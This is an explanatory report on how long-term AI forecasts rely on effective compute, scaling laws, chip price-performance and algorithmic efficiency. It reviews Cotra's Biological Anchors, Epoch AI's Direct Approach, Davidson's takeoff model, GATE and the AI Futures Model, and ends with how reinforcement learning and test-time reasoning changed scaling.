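# Long-term AI forecasts and today's architectures: scaling, Moore's law and quantum computing

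## What goes into a long-term AI forecast

A long-term AI forecast estimates what AI will be able to do many years from now, or the year in which it will reach a stated ability, such as doing most desk work. Forecasters measure what has gone into AI systems over the past decade or so, chiefly money, chips and better methods, then fit a trend to each and extend it. They seldom try to guess at future inventions. Most of the measurements come from one short period and one way of building AI, so a forecast for 2040 may be wrong if people switch to a different kind of model or chip, or if budgets stop growing at their present pace.

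Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). An architecture is the design of a neural network, meaning which calculations it does and how information flows between them. Most leading models use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its attention layers let each part of the input draw on every other part.

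As developers increase a model's size, training data and compute, its error falls along a fairly smooth curve. For a language model, this is the error in predicting the next piece of text. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to that curve. Its common form is error = floor + k / Cᵇ, where C is training compute, k and b are constants estimated from experiments, and the floor is the error that no amount of training removes. Each tenfold increase in C divides the error above the floor by the same number.

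Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. People often call its growth Moore's law, but strictly speaking, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Algorithmic efficiency rises as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, is a standard point of comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's performance with one forty-fourth of the original compute.

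### Effective compute

Forecasters multiply three of these trends into a single quantity:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying dollars by calculations per dollar gives the amount of physical calculation a developer can afford. The last factor converts this into effective compute, the amount the developer would have needed with older methods. Suppose a laboratory doubles its budget, buys chips that do 50% more calculation per dollar, and finds a method that needs a third as much compute for the same result. It can do three times as much calculation as before, and its effective compute is nine times as large.

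In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it matches human ability, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that investment in AI hardware grows 2.5× a year, price-performance 1.5× and algorithmic efficiency 3×. Multiplied together, the three factors increase effective compute 11.25× a year, which they round down to 10×. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years.

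| Factor | Growth per year | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.5× | 6.25× | about 9,500× |
| Price-performance | 1.5× | 2.25× | about 58× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 9× | about 59,000× |
| Effective compute, unrounded | 11.25× | about 127× | about 32 billion× |

Rounding 11.25 down to 10 removes two-thirds of the ten-year total. Better chips contribute the least to the growth, although they have by far the longest record, about six decades at roughly this pace. Genewein and colleagues rely on about ten years of data for the two factors that contribute most.

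According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, almost exactly the DeepMind figure. But the compute for training frontier language models is growing 5× a year, and the cost of training is growing 3.5×, well above DeepMind's 2.5×. Part of the difference comes from whose spending is counted. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, and that already includes the improvement in the chips, so spending on them must be growing by nearer 1.7×. If both trends hold, the largest training runs will take up a growing share of the world's chips, which cannot go on indefinitely. Replacing the first two DeepMind factors with Epoch AI's 5× and keeping 3× for algorithms gives a factor of about 580 billion over a decade, nearly sixty times the headline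 figure.

Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain factor. DeepMind's figure of 3× is cautious, and the same report cites an estimate of 6×. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also estimates about 3×, by taking the fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score on open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6× a year when training data and model size stay fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

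These numbers do not all measure the same thing. The 10× includes better training data and the later stages of training, both of which matter a great deal in current models. But different definitions account for only part of the spread. Outsiders often do not know how much compute a model took, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. Some of the statistical methods also assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, which is false. According to the Epoch AI article, correcting for this might make one well-known estimate up to nine times slower.

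Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with no growth in chips or human researchers. This happened in 49% of the simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. So the constant 3× in the table could be too low as well as too high, and might not stay constant.

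Another difficulty is that people can easily treat the identity's three factors as independent. An earlier analysis found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retested many of the improvements from those years on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from the switch from the LSTM (long short-term memory network, an older design that reads text one step at a time) to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Together with a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, this switch accounts for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

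If that is right, much of the trend line's apparent improvement in methods comes from giving one good architecture more compute, and a slowdown in spending would also slow measured efficiency gains. Genewein and colleagues instead credit many small changes that add up. Experiments support the single large change, at least for the first stage of training language models, but the evidence is not strong because the experiments stop at around 10¹⁸ FLOP and the experimenters extrapolated to 10²³.

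### From effective compute to capability

Ten billion times more effective compute does not by itself determine what AI will be able to do. A developer could use it to run ten billion copies of today's models for every one running now, with no copy more capable than before. Or the developer could train much larger models, in which case the result depends on how ability grows with compute. If each further step in ability requires ten times as much compute as the last, a decade of growth at this pace yields ten steps. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows ten-billion-fold. The DeepMind paper treats this relationship as the harder half of the problem and leaves open where between those two cases the truth lies.

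Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use an equation to relate compute to AI ability. They measure ability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time. They assume that the time horizon H depends only on effective training compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and physical training compute C, so H = F(A × C). From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at steady exponential rates. Under their assumptions, F must then be a power law, H = k(A × C)ᵞ, so every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

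They also assume that experiments, which need compute, drive progress in algorithms, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows towards 2030, they find that AI able to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

The weak point is F. Its shape comes from six years of data, and as the three authors acknowledge, nothing guarantees that it will hold afterwards. There are already signs that the relationship is weakening. The Epoch AI article, from early 2026, notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suggests better data as the likely reason. A forecaster can always attribute such gains to algorithmic efficiency, but then the least certain factor in the identity has to account for whatever the second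 step fails to explain.

### Where the present enters

A forecast of this kind depends on today's architecture, chips and rate of investment. The architecture matters twice, because the efficiency trend and the curve from compute to capability both come largely from transformers. For chips, steady growth of 1.5× a year in calculation per dollar depends on engineers continuing to find improvements, as they have for decades by shrinking transistors on silicon.

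Investment growth is the trend whose end is easiest to foresee. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a current frontier training run costs roughly $500 million. If that cost grew 3.5× a year for ten more years, it would reach about $138 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Spending growth must therefore slow at some point, but it is unclear when. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if spending growth stopped, improvements in price-performance and algorithms alone would still cut the compute cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year, or about a million-fold over a decade. That estimate is too optimistic if efficiency gains themselves depend on growing compute.

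Some forecasters state these conditions openly. Epoch AI's 2023 paper *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* bases the timing of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the economy as much as an industrial revolution) on the training compute it requires and the growth rates of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. This works only if such AI comes from something like present deep learning.

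### Evolving a paradigm and replacing it

The present paradigm is a large transformer that developers pretrain on vast amounts of mostly human-made data, refine with further training, and give time to reason when someone uses it. The further training includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later training stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute use. They call such changes evolutions because developers add a stage or a component and keep the rest. Much of what researchers now want, such as models that keep learning after release or have a working memory without a fixed limit, would also be an evolution if they can add it to existing models.

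A paradigm shift replaces the basic architecture or the learning method. The DeepMind report mentions networks of spiking neurons on brain-like chips, analog computing, and models trained by reinforcement learning from the start instead of by predicting text. The line between paradigm shifts and evolutions is not sharp. The report lists Mamba, a design that avoids attention's compute-heavy comparison of every part of the input with every other, as an evolution, although a model that dropped attention altogether would have a new architecture on most definitions.

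The difference matters to forecasters mainly because it determines whether old measurements still apply. They do after an evolution, perhaps with an adjustment, but after a shift researchers have to measure the constants in the scaling law again, and the demand for money, energy and particular kinds of chip may change too. Genewein and colleagues conclude that predicting true shifts is nearly impossible and that forecasts reaching beyond one are close to vacuous. That seems slightly too strong. The move from the LSTM to the transformer was a change of architecture, and the long-run efficiency trend continued through it. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the move supplied most of the trend. A trend line can thus include shifts that nobody foresaw, though one such event in a dozen years is very little to estimate a rate from.

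### Two years and fifteen years

Errors in an estimated growth rate compound over time. Two of the estimates of algorithmic efficiency above, 3× a year and 1.6× a year, imply total gains that differ by a factor of 3.5 after two years and about 12,000 after fifteen.

Forecast dates are less sensitive to the growth rate than forecast quantities are. With the other two DeepMind factors unchanged, the lower rate reduces total growth from 11.25× to 6× a year. The slower trend reaches the faster trend's two-year level of effective compute about eight months late, and the fifteen-year level about five years late.

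Fast growth also reduces how much errors in the second step shift the forecast date. In the 2023 Epoch AI framework, the estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI is centred on about 10³² FLOP, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand either way. At tenfold growth a year, a factor of a thousand takes three years. If spending and algorithms stood still and only chips improved, at 1.5× a year, it would take seventeen years.

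Two-year and fifteen-year forecasts also differ because much of what will happen in the next two years is already under way. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's count, so most of the largest computers of 2028 are already projects today. Fifteen years is long enough for several generations of chips, for investors to change their minds more than once, and for a new architecture to spread through the industry, as the transformer did in less than ten. Bengio and colleagues consider continued exponential growth in the inputs feasible until around 2030 and describe the path after that as even harder to forecast. Past that point, a forecaster may have the wrong formula as well as the wrong growth rates. Doubt about the formula is called structural uncertainty, and wider error bars on the three factors do not cover it.

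## How forecasting models build in present technology

In most AI forecasting models, the forecaster estimates how much effective compute a given ability requires, then projects when a developer will be able to afford it. The models differ mainly in the first step. Ajeya Cotra derived the requirement from the human brain and from evolution, Epoch AI from the scaling laws of language models, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from the length of coding tasks that AI can finish. The basis for this estimate mostly determines how much of today's technology a forecast takes for granted.

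### Biological Anchors

Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra assumed would be a single trained model running in many copies. The report circulated as a draft of more than 200 pages and became the reference point for most later models.

Cotra treated the brain as proof that a finite amount of calculation can produce general intelligence, and tried to estimate that amount. Nobody can say exactly what counts as "training" a brain, so she used six hypotheses, or anchors, and divided 90% of her confidence among them. The other 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI gives the medians and weights:

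| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's calculation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that matches the brain's processing and learns from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
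| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the calculation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor calculated about as fast as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. For the three neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, she started with the brain's calculations per second and worked out how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a network of that power would have if it had the same proportions as existing networks. She then used scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need.

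Finally, Cotra allowed for the effective horizon length, meaning how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is one sentence for a true-or-false question about a sentence, but could be months of activity for a skill like running a company. She called this the largest uncertainty in the report, and her range for it spans a factor of a billion.

To find out when a developer could pay for all this, Cotra drew three curves from 2025 to 2100. Each rises exponentially and then levels off:

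- **Spending** on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025, doubles about every two years, and stops at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra chose the ceiling by looking at the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.
- **Hardware prices** halve about every 2.5 years until a dollar buys a million times as much calculation.
- **Algorithms** halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a total gain of between ten and 100,000 times, depending on the anchor.

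Cotra's hardware curve relies little on Moore's law. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts, breaks down her account of how chips could become about 144 times cheaper per calculation in 20 years. More efficient transistors supply a factor of three, and chip designs specialised for deep learning supply a factor of six. The remaining factor of eight comes from cheaper production, since chipmakers could spread their costs over more years and more units once designs change more slowly. Cotra considered the hardware curve the part of her forecast most likely to be knowably wrong, and trusted it only to about 2040. She thought optical computing or other exotic hardware might eventually break through the curve's ceiling, but did not include such hardware in the forecast.

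Combining the anchors with the curves gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 and in 2022 moved it to 2040.

Cotra's model uses present technology as a unit of measurement. It expresses a biological quantity in FLOP at 2020 algorithmic efficiency, then assumes that efficiency improves. The 2020 algorithms were not all transformers, and the lifetime and evolution anchors do not depend on attention layers. If a better architecture replaced the transformer, the forecaster could record it as a jump on the algorithm curve and keep the rest of the model. A model fitted to the recent performance of transformers could not be adjusted this way. Cotra's model is only partly independent of current architectures, however, because the neural network anchors take their proportions and data requirements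 from existing networks.

In an external review of the report, Lin questioned the underlying assumption. She gave reasons why the architectures of 2022 might never scale to general intelligence, and argued that nobody knows how to specify a set of architectures that both contains a suitable one and is small enough to search. Without such a set, the evolution anchor is not a safe upper limit. Evolution found the brain, but engineers with the same amount of compute might search the wrong architectures.

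### How Cotra's inputs compared with later data

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a March 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on John Crox's review of the successor model to compare the inputs with six years of later data from Epoch AI. Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute, and so foresaw much of the data-centre boom. She was badly wrong on algorithms, assuming a gain of about 30% a year where Epoch AI found about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year, compared with her forecast of 3.6×, and algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of her underestimate on a logarithmic scale.

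The error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, on which she wrote that she had spent less time than on any other main component. Her chief source was the AlexNet comparison, which covered six image-recognition models and showed the compute requirement halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that progress on a broad, transformative task would be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research suggested that efficiency grows faster on hard targets, and that matching AlexNet was an easy target where researchers had already made the simple improvements.

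That verdict depends somewhat on what counts as an algorithm. Halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7× a year, close to the 1.6× that Gundlach found with data and model size held fixed, so Cotra's source was about right by that narrow measure. But the broader measure, which counts better data and later training stages, is more useful for predicting when AI will gain an ability.

The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Without the ceilings, growth of 3.6× a year would reach the medium-horizon anchor from there in 21 years, and growth of 10.7× a year would reach it in 11. The choice of anchors mattered less than critics expected, because the extremes offset each other. A weighted average of the exponents gives about 10³⁴·⁸ FLOP, a little over twice the medium-horizon anchor alone.

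In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on forecasting questions) and 89 subject experts. Some of the questions matched inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and got a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the chance by 2030 as 3%.

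Hadshar found that some of these inputs were wrong within a year, although the forecasters had two more years of data than Cotra and were predicting a nearer date. In one team, five of the eight people forecasting hardware prices used faulty data, and many forecasters on that question relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. One team's median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was $25 million, but Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million. Others argued that training budgets had stopped growing, that training text was running out, or that funding was no longer easy to get. These arguments were reasonable, and the last two may yet matter, but each led forecasters to expect a trend to break just before it sped up.

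Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected that a paradigm shift was coming that no curve for "algorithmic progress" could represent. Astral Codex Ten judged that no such shift had arrived by early 2026. Yudkowsky had also argued that if deep learning needed until the 2050s to produce advanced AI, researchers would probably find something better first, so a late date was unlikely either way. Cotra partly agreed. She thought her model understated the chances of advanced AI at long range, because by then the field would have found routes that did not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. Doubting that the transformer will last is therefore not automatically a reason to expect advanced AI later.

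### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which uses a test of writing in place of a comparison with the brain. It estimates how much compute would produce a model whose scientific work an expert could not tell from a human scientist's, even over the length of a whole paper. Such a model could presumably do the reasoning a paper requires, and cheap scientific reasoning would be transformative.

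The calculation starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to transformers in 2022:

L = E + 306 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting each token (a word or part of a word), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is again the floor. The excess L − E measures how much evidence an average token gives a judge trying to work out whether a machine wrote the text, so the judge has to read more as the excess shrinks.

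An ideal judge needs about 2.2 / (L − E) tokens to reach odds of nine to one. Epoch AI assumed that people would need about 53 times as many, a figure from an internal poll that the researchers called perhaps their most subjective input. Another poll put the length over which the machine must pass at between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. For a length of 21,000 tokens, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, the excess error (L − E) must fall to about 0.0055. The model that reaches this error with the least compute has around 10¹⁵ parameters, trains on 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, and uses about 10³⁴ FLOP.

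The researchers regard such figures as soft upper limits, because there may be ways to automate reasoning that take less computation than imitating human text. They therefore move the requirement towards 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, by multiplying the gap between the two in orders of magnitude by 5/7. In this example, 10³⁴ FLOP becomes roughly 10³¹·⁴.

The second step resembles Cotra's, with newer data and a ceiling on each trend. The central estimate for algorithmic progress is 2.5× a year, based on computer vision and adjusted for the change of field. Chips follow the historical growth in the speed of leading processors, plus gains of up to 250 times from specialisation. The default settings give a median date of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 91% by 2100. The default median was 2036 before Epoch AI revised its growth rates for spending and algorithms,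 among other changes.

Epoch AI warned readers not to take these numbers as its overall view. In its 2023 article on the compute-based framework, it put the chance of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%, well below what the default settings imply.

The Direct Approach depends on present technology much more than Biological Anchors does. Its compute requirement comes from a curve fitted to transformers trained on internet text, extended by many orders of magnitude to a training set far larger than the public internet. Epoch AI states that this upper limit should be within a few orders of magnitude of the true requirement only if autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, remain the dominant approach. Later training stages already weaken the link between predicting text and solving problems, because reinforcement learning can improve a model's problem-solving without improving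 its text prediction. This probably makes the Direct Approach overestimate the compute required, as an upper limit may, but it also makes the curve less informative.

### Adding feedback from automation

In all the models described so far, compute and algorithms improve at rates the forecaster chooses in advance. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, lets AI affect those rates. Takeoff here means the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it.

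Davidson based his compute requirement for full automation mostly on Cotra's anchors. He then estimated how much less compute an AI would need to do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value. His best guess was a factor of 10,000. In his model, AI gradually takes over more tasks between those two points, including some in chip and algorithm research, and the extra research effort speeds up progress towards the next tasks.

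The research part uses a semi-endogenous growth model, an economist's term for one in which progress depends on research effort but ideas get harder to find. A simple version is:

growth rate of A = c × Rᵃ / Aᵇ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and a, b and c are constants. With R fixed, growth slows as A rises. If a rise in A leads to AI that adds enough research effort, growth can speed up instead.

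Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to being able to do all of them, and would be clearly superhuman within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Closing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute in three years requires growth of about 21× a year, roughly twice the recent rate. Davidson's settings put full automation at around 2040. When Crox replaced the early growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and updated the estimate of how much research AI could already automate, the date moved to about 2030.

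GATE, which Ege Erdil and others published through Epoch AI in 2025, combines a similar account of automation with a model of the whole economy, in which returns from automation influence investment in AI. With median settings, it gives a date of 2034, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

In both models, chip price-performance depends on research effort, some of it automated, rather than following a fixed trend. A slowdown in Moore's law would therefore appear in them as hardware ideas getting harder to find. This helps if the slowdown is gradual, but the models' constants still come from the silicon era. Architecture affects the forecasts mainly through the 10,000-fold compute gap. If today's methods could automate most office work but failed completely on a few essential research tasks, the gap would be much larger, or no amount of compute would close it.

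### The AI Futures Model

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue that AI's measured performance is now better evidence for forecasting than the human brain. They take the trend in the time horizon of coding systems, which the evaluation group METR measures, and extend it to the "Automated Coder" milestone, when AI could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. They use the result to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires.

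The model adds three things to a straight extension of the trend. Investment, chips and staff may grow more slowly in future. AI may speed up AI research. Each doubling of the time horizon may also take less extra compute than the one before, since an AI that beats people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Two later stages cover how AI automates research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how progress may accelerate once AI does all the research. The forecasters run the calculation many times with different settings to get a range of dates.

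The third addition greatly changes the result. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, assuming a plain exponential trend delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the one parameter controlling this effect can move the date from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative.

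The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update that year added two more ways to set the compute requirement, because it is unclear what finite time horizon, if any, would correspond to replacing a coding staff.

The first addition is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo assumed that uplift is 2× today, that an Automated Coder arrives when it reaches 20×, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. The second addition is AI company revenue, which the forecasters relate to a general index of model ability. All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than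 it appears, because the same people chose the settings for each method. They acknowledged that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

Of these models, this one depends most heavily on the present paradigm, because it uses a few years of measurements from one kind of system, mostly on software tasks. In a footnote to the 2025 release, the AI Futures Project suggests as a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. It rejects confidently extending this trend for thirty years, although some simulations run past 2050. Kokotajlo wondered whether to represent new paradigms as a yearly chance that the slope changes. The 2026 update goes further and calls it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines capability, which casts doubt on the basic quantity in all of these models.

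### How much depends on single inputs

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues call the compute-based models extremely sensitive to their parameters. Modest changes to the estimate of the brain's efficiency can move Cotra's dates by decades. In Davidson's model, uncertain guesses about how fast and how far AI can automate research dominate the result. The reviewers also found that nobody had systematically replicated either model or subjected it to adversarial testing. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model tested new inputs but not the equations.

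The ceilings on growth explain much of why forecasts can shift by decades under some assumptions but change little when Cotra's more extreme anchors are dropped. While spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency are all rising, a tenfold higher compute requirement delays the forecast date by only a few years. Once spending has reached its maximum share of GDP and chips have reached their limit, the same increase can add decades or put the target out of reach. Forecast dates in the 2030s therefore depend little on the assumptions about where growth stops, while dates in the second half of the century depend on them almost entirely.

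Cold Takes, a blog by Holden Karnofsky, singled out two conclusions from Cotra's report that rest on fewer estimates than others: models would soon approach the brain in size, and if growth continued at the rates she projected, the computation for even the most demanding anchors would probably become affordable this century. Neither gives a date for transformative AI, and the second still depends on chips continuing to improve.

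| Model | Quantity extrapolated | Assumption about architecture | Assumption about chips | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors (2020) | Affordable compute, against the brain's and evolution's | Some trainable network can match the brain; 2020 algorithms set the unit | Price halves every 2.5 years, up to a million-fold gain | No known type of network scales to general intelligence; growth rates differ from the curves |
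| Direct Approach (2023) | Text-prediction error as compute grows | Autoregressive models stay dominant | Past gains continue, with up to 250× from specialisation | The scaling law bends; imitating text stops being the main route to ability |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Share of tasks that AI can do | More compute eventually automates every cognitive task | Research, partly automated, keeps improving them | A few essential research tasks resist automation |
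| GATE (2025) | Automation and investment across the economy | As in Davidson's model | As in Davidson's model | The same, or investors pull back early |
| AI Futures Model (2025–26) | Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue | Current trends in coding ability carry on to full automation | Compute keeps growing, but more slowly | The trend changes slope; compute stops predicting ability |

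## Whether more compute keeps producing more capability

The forecasts above all assume that more compute will produce more capable AI. Scaling laws are the best-known evidence for this, but they describe only pretraining. Between 2023 and 2025, most of the gains at one leading laboratory came from other stages, and overall progress sped up.

### What the formulas predict

A language model's error on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. The loss is the average error over a large sample of unseen text. Researchers also quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is as uncertain about the next token as it would be about the roll of a fair seven-sided die.

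In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the loss L fell as a power of the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C, as long as the other inputs were not holding the model back:

L ∝ N^−0.076  L ∝ D^−0.095  L ∝ C^−0.050

Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Kaplan's team advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models.

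Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in 2022, after training more than 400 models. Their formula, which underlies the Direct Approach, has separate terms for parameters and data, and implies that developers should increase the two in roughly equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and took about the same compute to train.

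Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. If a developer always splits compute between N and D in the best way, the two error terms shrink at the same rate, and Hoffmann's formula reduces to the form given at the start of this report:

L = E + k / C^0.15, where 0.15 ≈ (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28)

In the fit, loss cannot fall below about 1.69 (the constant E), and Chinchilla's loss is about 1.94. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the gap above that minimum, which is 0.25 for Chinchilla, by about 30%.

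| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Error above the floor | Loss, 2022 formula | Loss, 2020 formula from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.25 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 10× | 0.18 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| 100× | 0.12 | 1.81 | 1.54 |
| 1,000× | 0.09 | 1.78 | 1.37 |

Halving the error above the floor takes about ninety times as much compute, which is a little under three years of growth at 5× a year. The two formulas disagree badly outside the range of the experiments. After a hundredfold increase, the 2020 formula gives a loss below the 2022 floor. The two teams used different text, so the columns compare only the shapes of the curves. Kaplan's team knew their line had to level off, because nobody can predict language perfectly, but their data didn't show where.

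### From predicting text to doing useful work

The formulas predict a model's loss, but not which tasks it can do. Developers train and test a model to find out whether a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.87 lets it write working software.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, is an unusually direct record of this link. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of several models. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. OpenAI measures these values on its own codebase, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94.

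Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. He expects further large gains between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. A forecaster might therefore be able to use a scaling law to predict when a laboratory will reach 0.70, but not what the model will be able to do.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues similarly call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range and mention cases in which simple ones break down. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly.

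### Reinforcement learning and time to reason

By late 2024, press reports said that larger pretraining runs were no longer worth their cost. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", which would undermine AI laws based on the size of pretraining runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 after a much larger pretraining run, disappointed many observers. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released that August, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

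The news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) attributed this to two temporary causes. One was a shortage of chips. Each earlier GPT had taken about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP. Training it would have occupied at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for months, when the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. The other cause was that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

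Reinforcement learning was the main way, besides pretraining, to gain capability from more compute. The model attempts many tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning. Developers can then use more compute on each question by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts, which is called test-time scaling. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, its charts showed scores on a mathematics competition rising roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of both reinforcement-learning compute and reasoning time. As in pretraining, each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute again.

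At first, developers could greatly increase the compute used for reinforcement learning without a comparable increase in total compute, because they were spending so little on it. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the amount was small for every company, in a remark quoted by the newsletter Signal to Noise. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can multiply it by a hundred and only double the total. The next hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about fifty.

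On this view, progress should surge and then slow once reinforcement learning takes a large share of compute. Signal to Noise put that share at 80% by early 2026. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious, but on either account the period of easy gains is mostly over.

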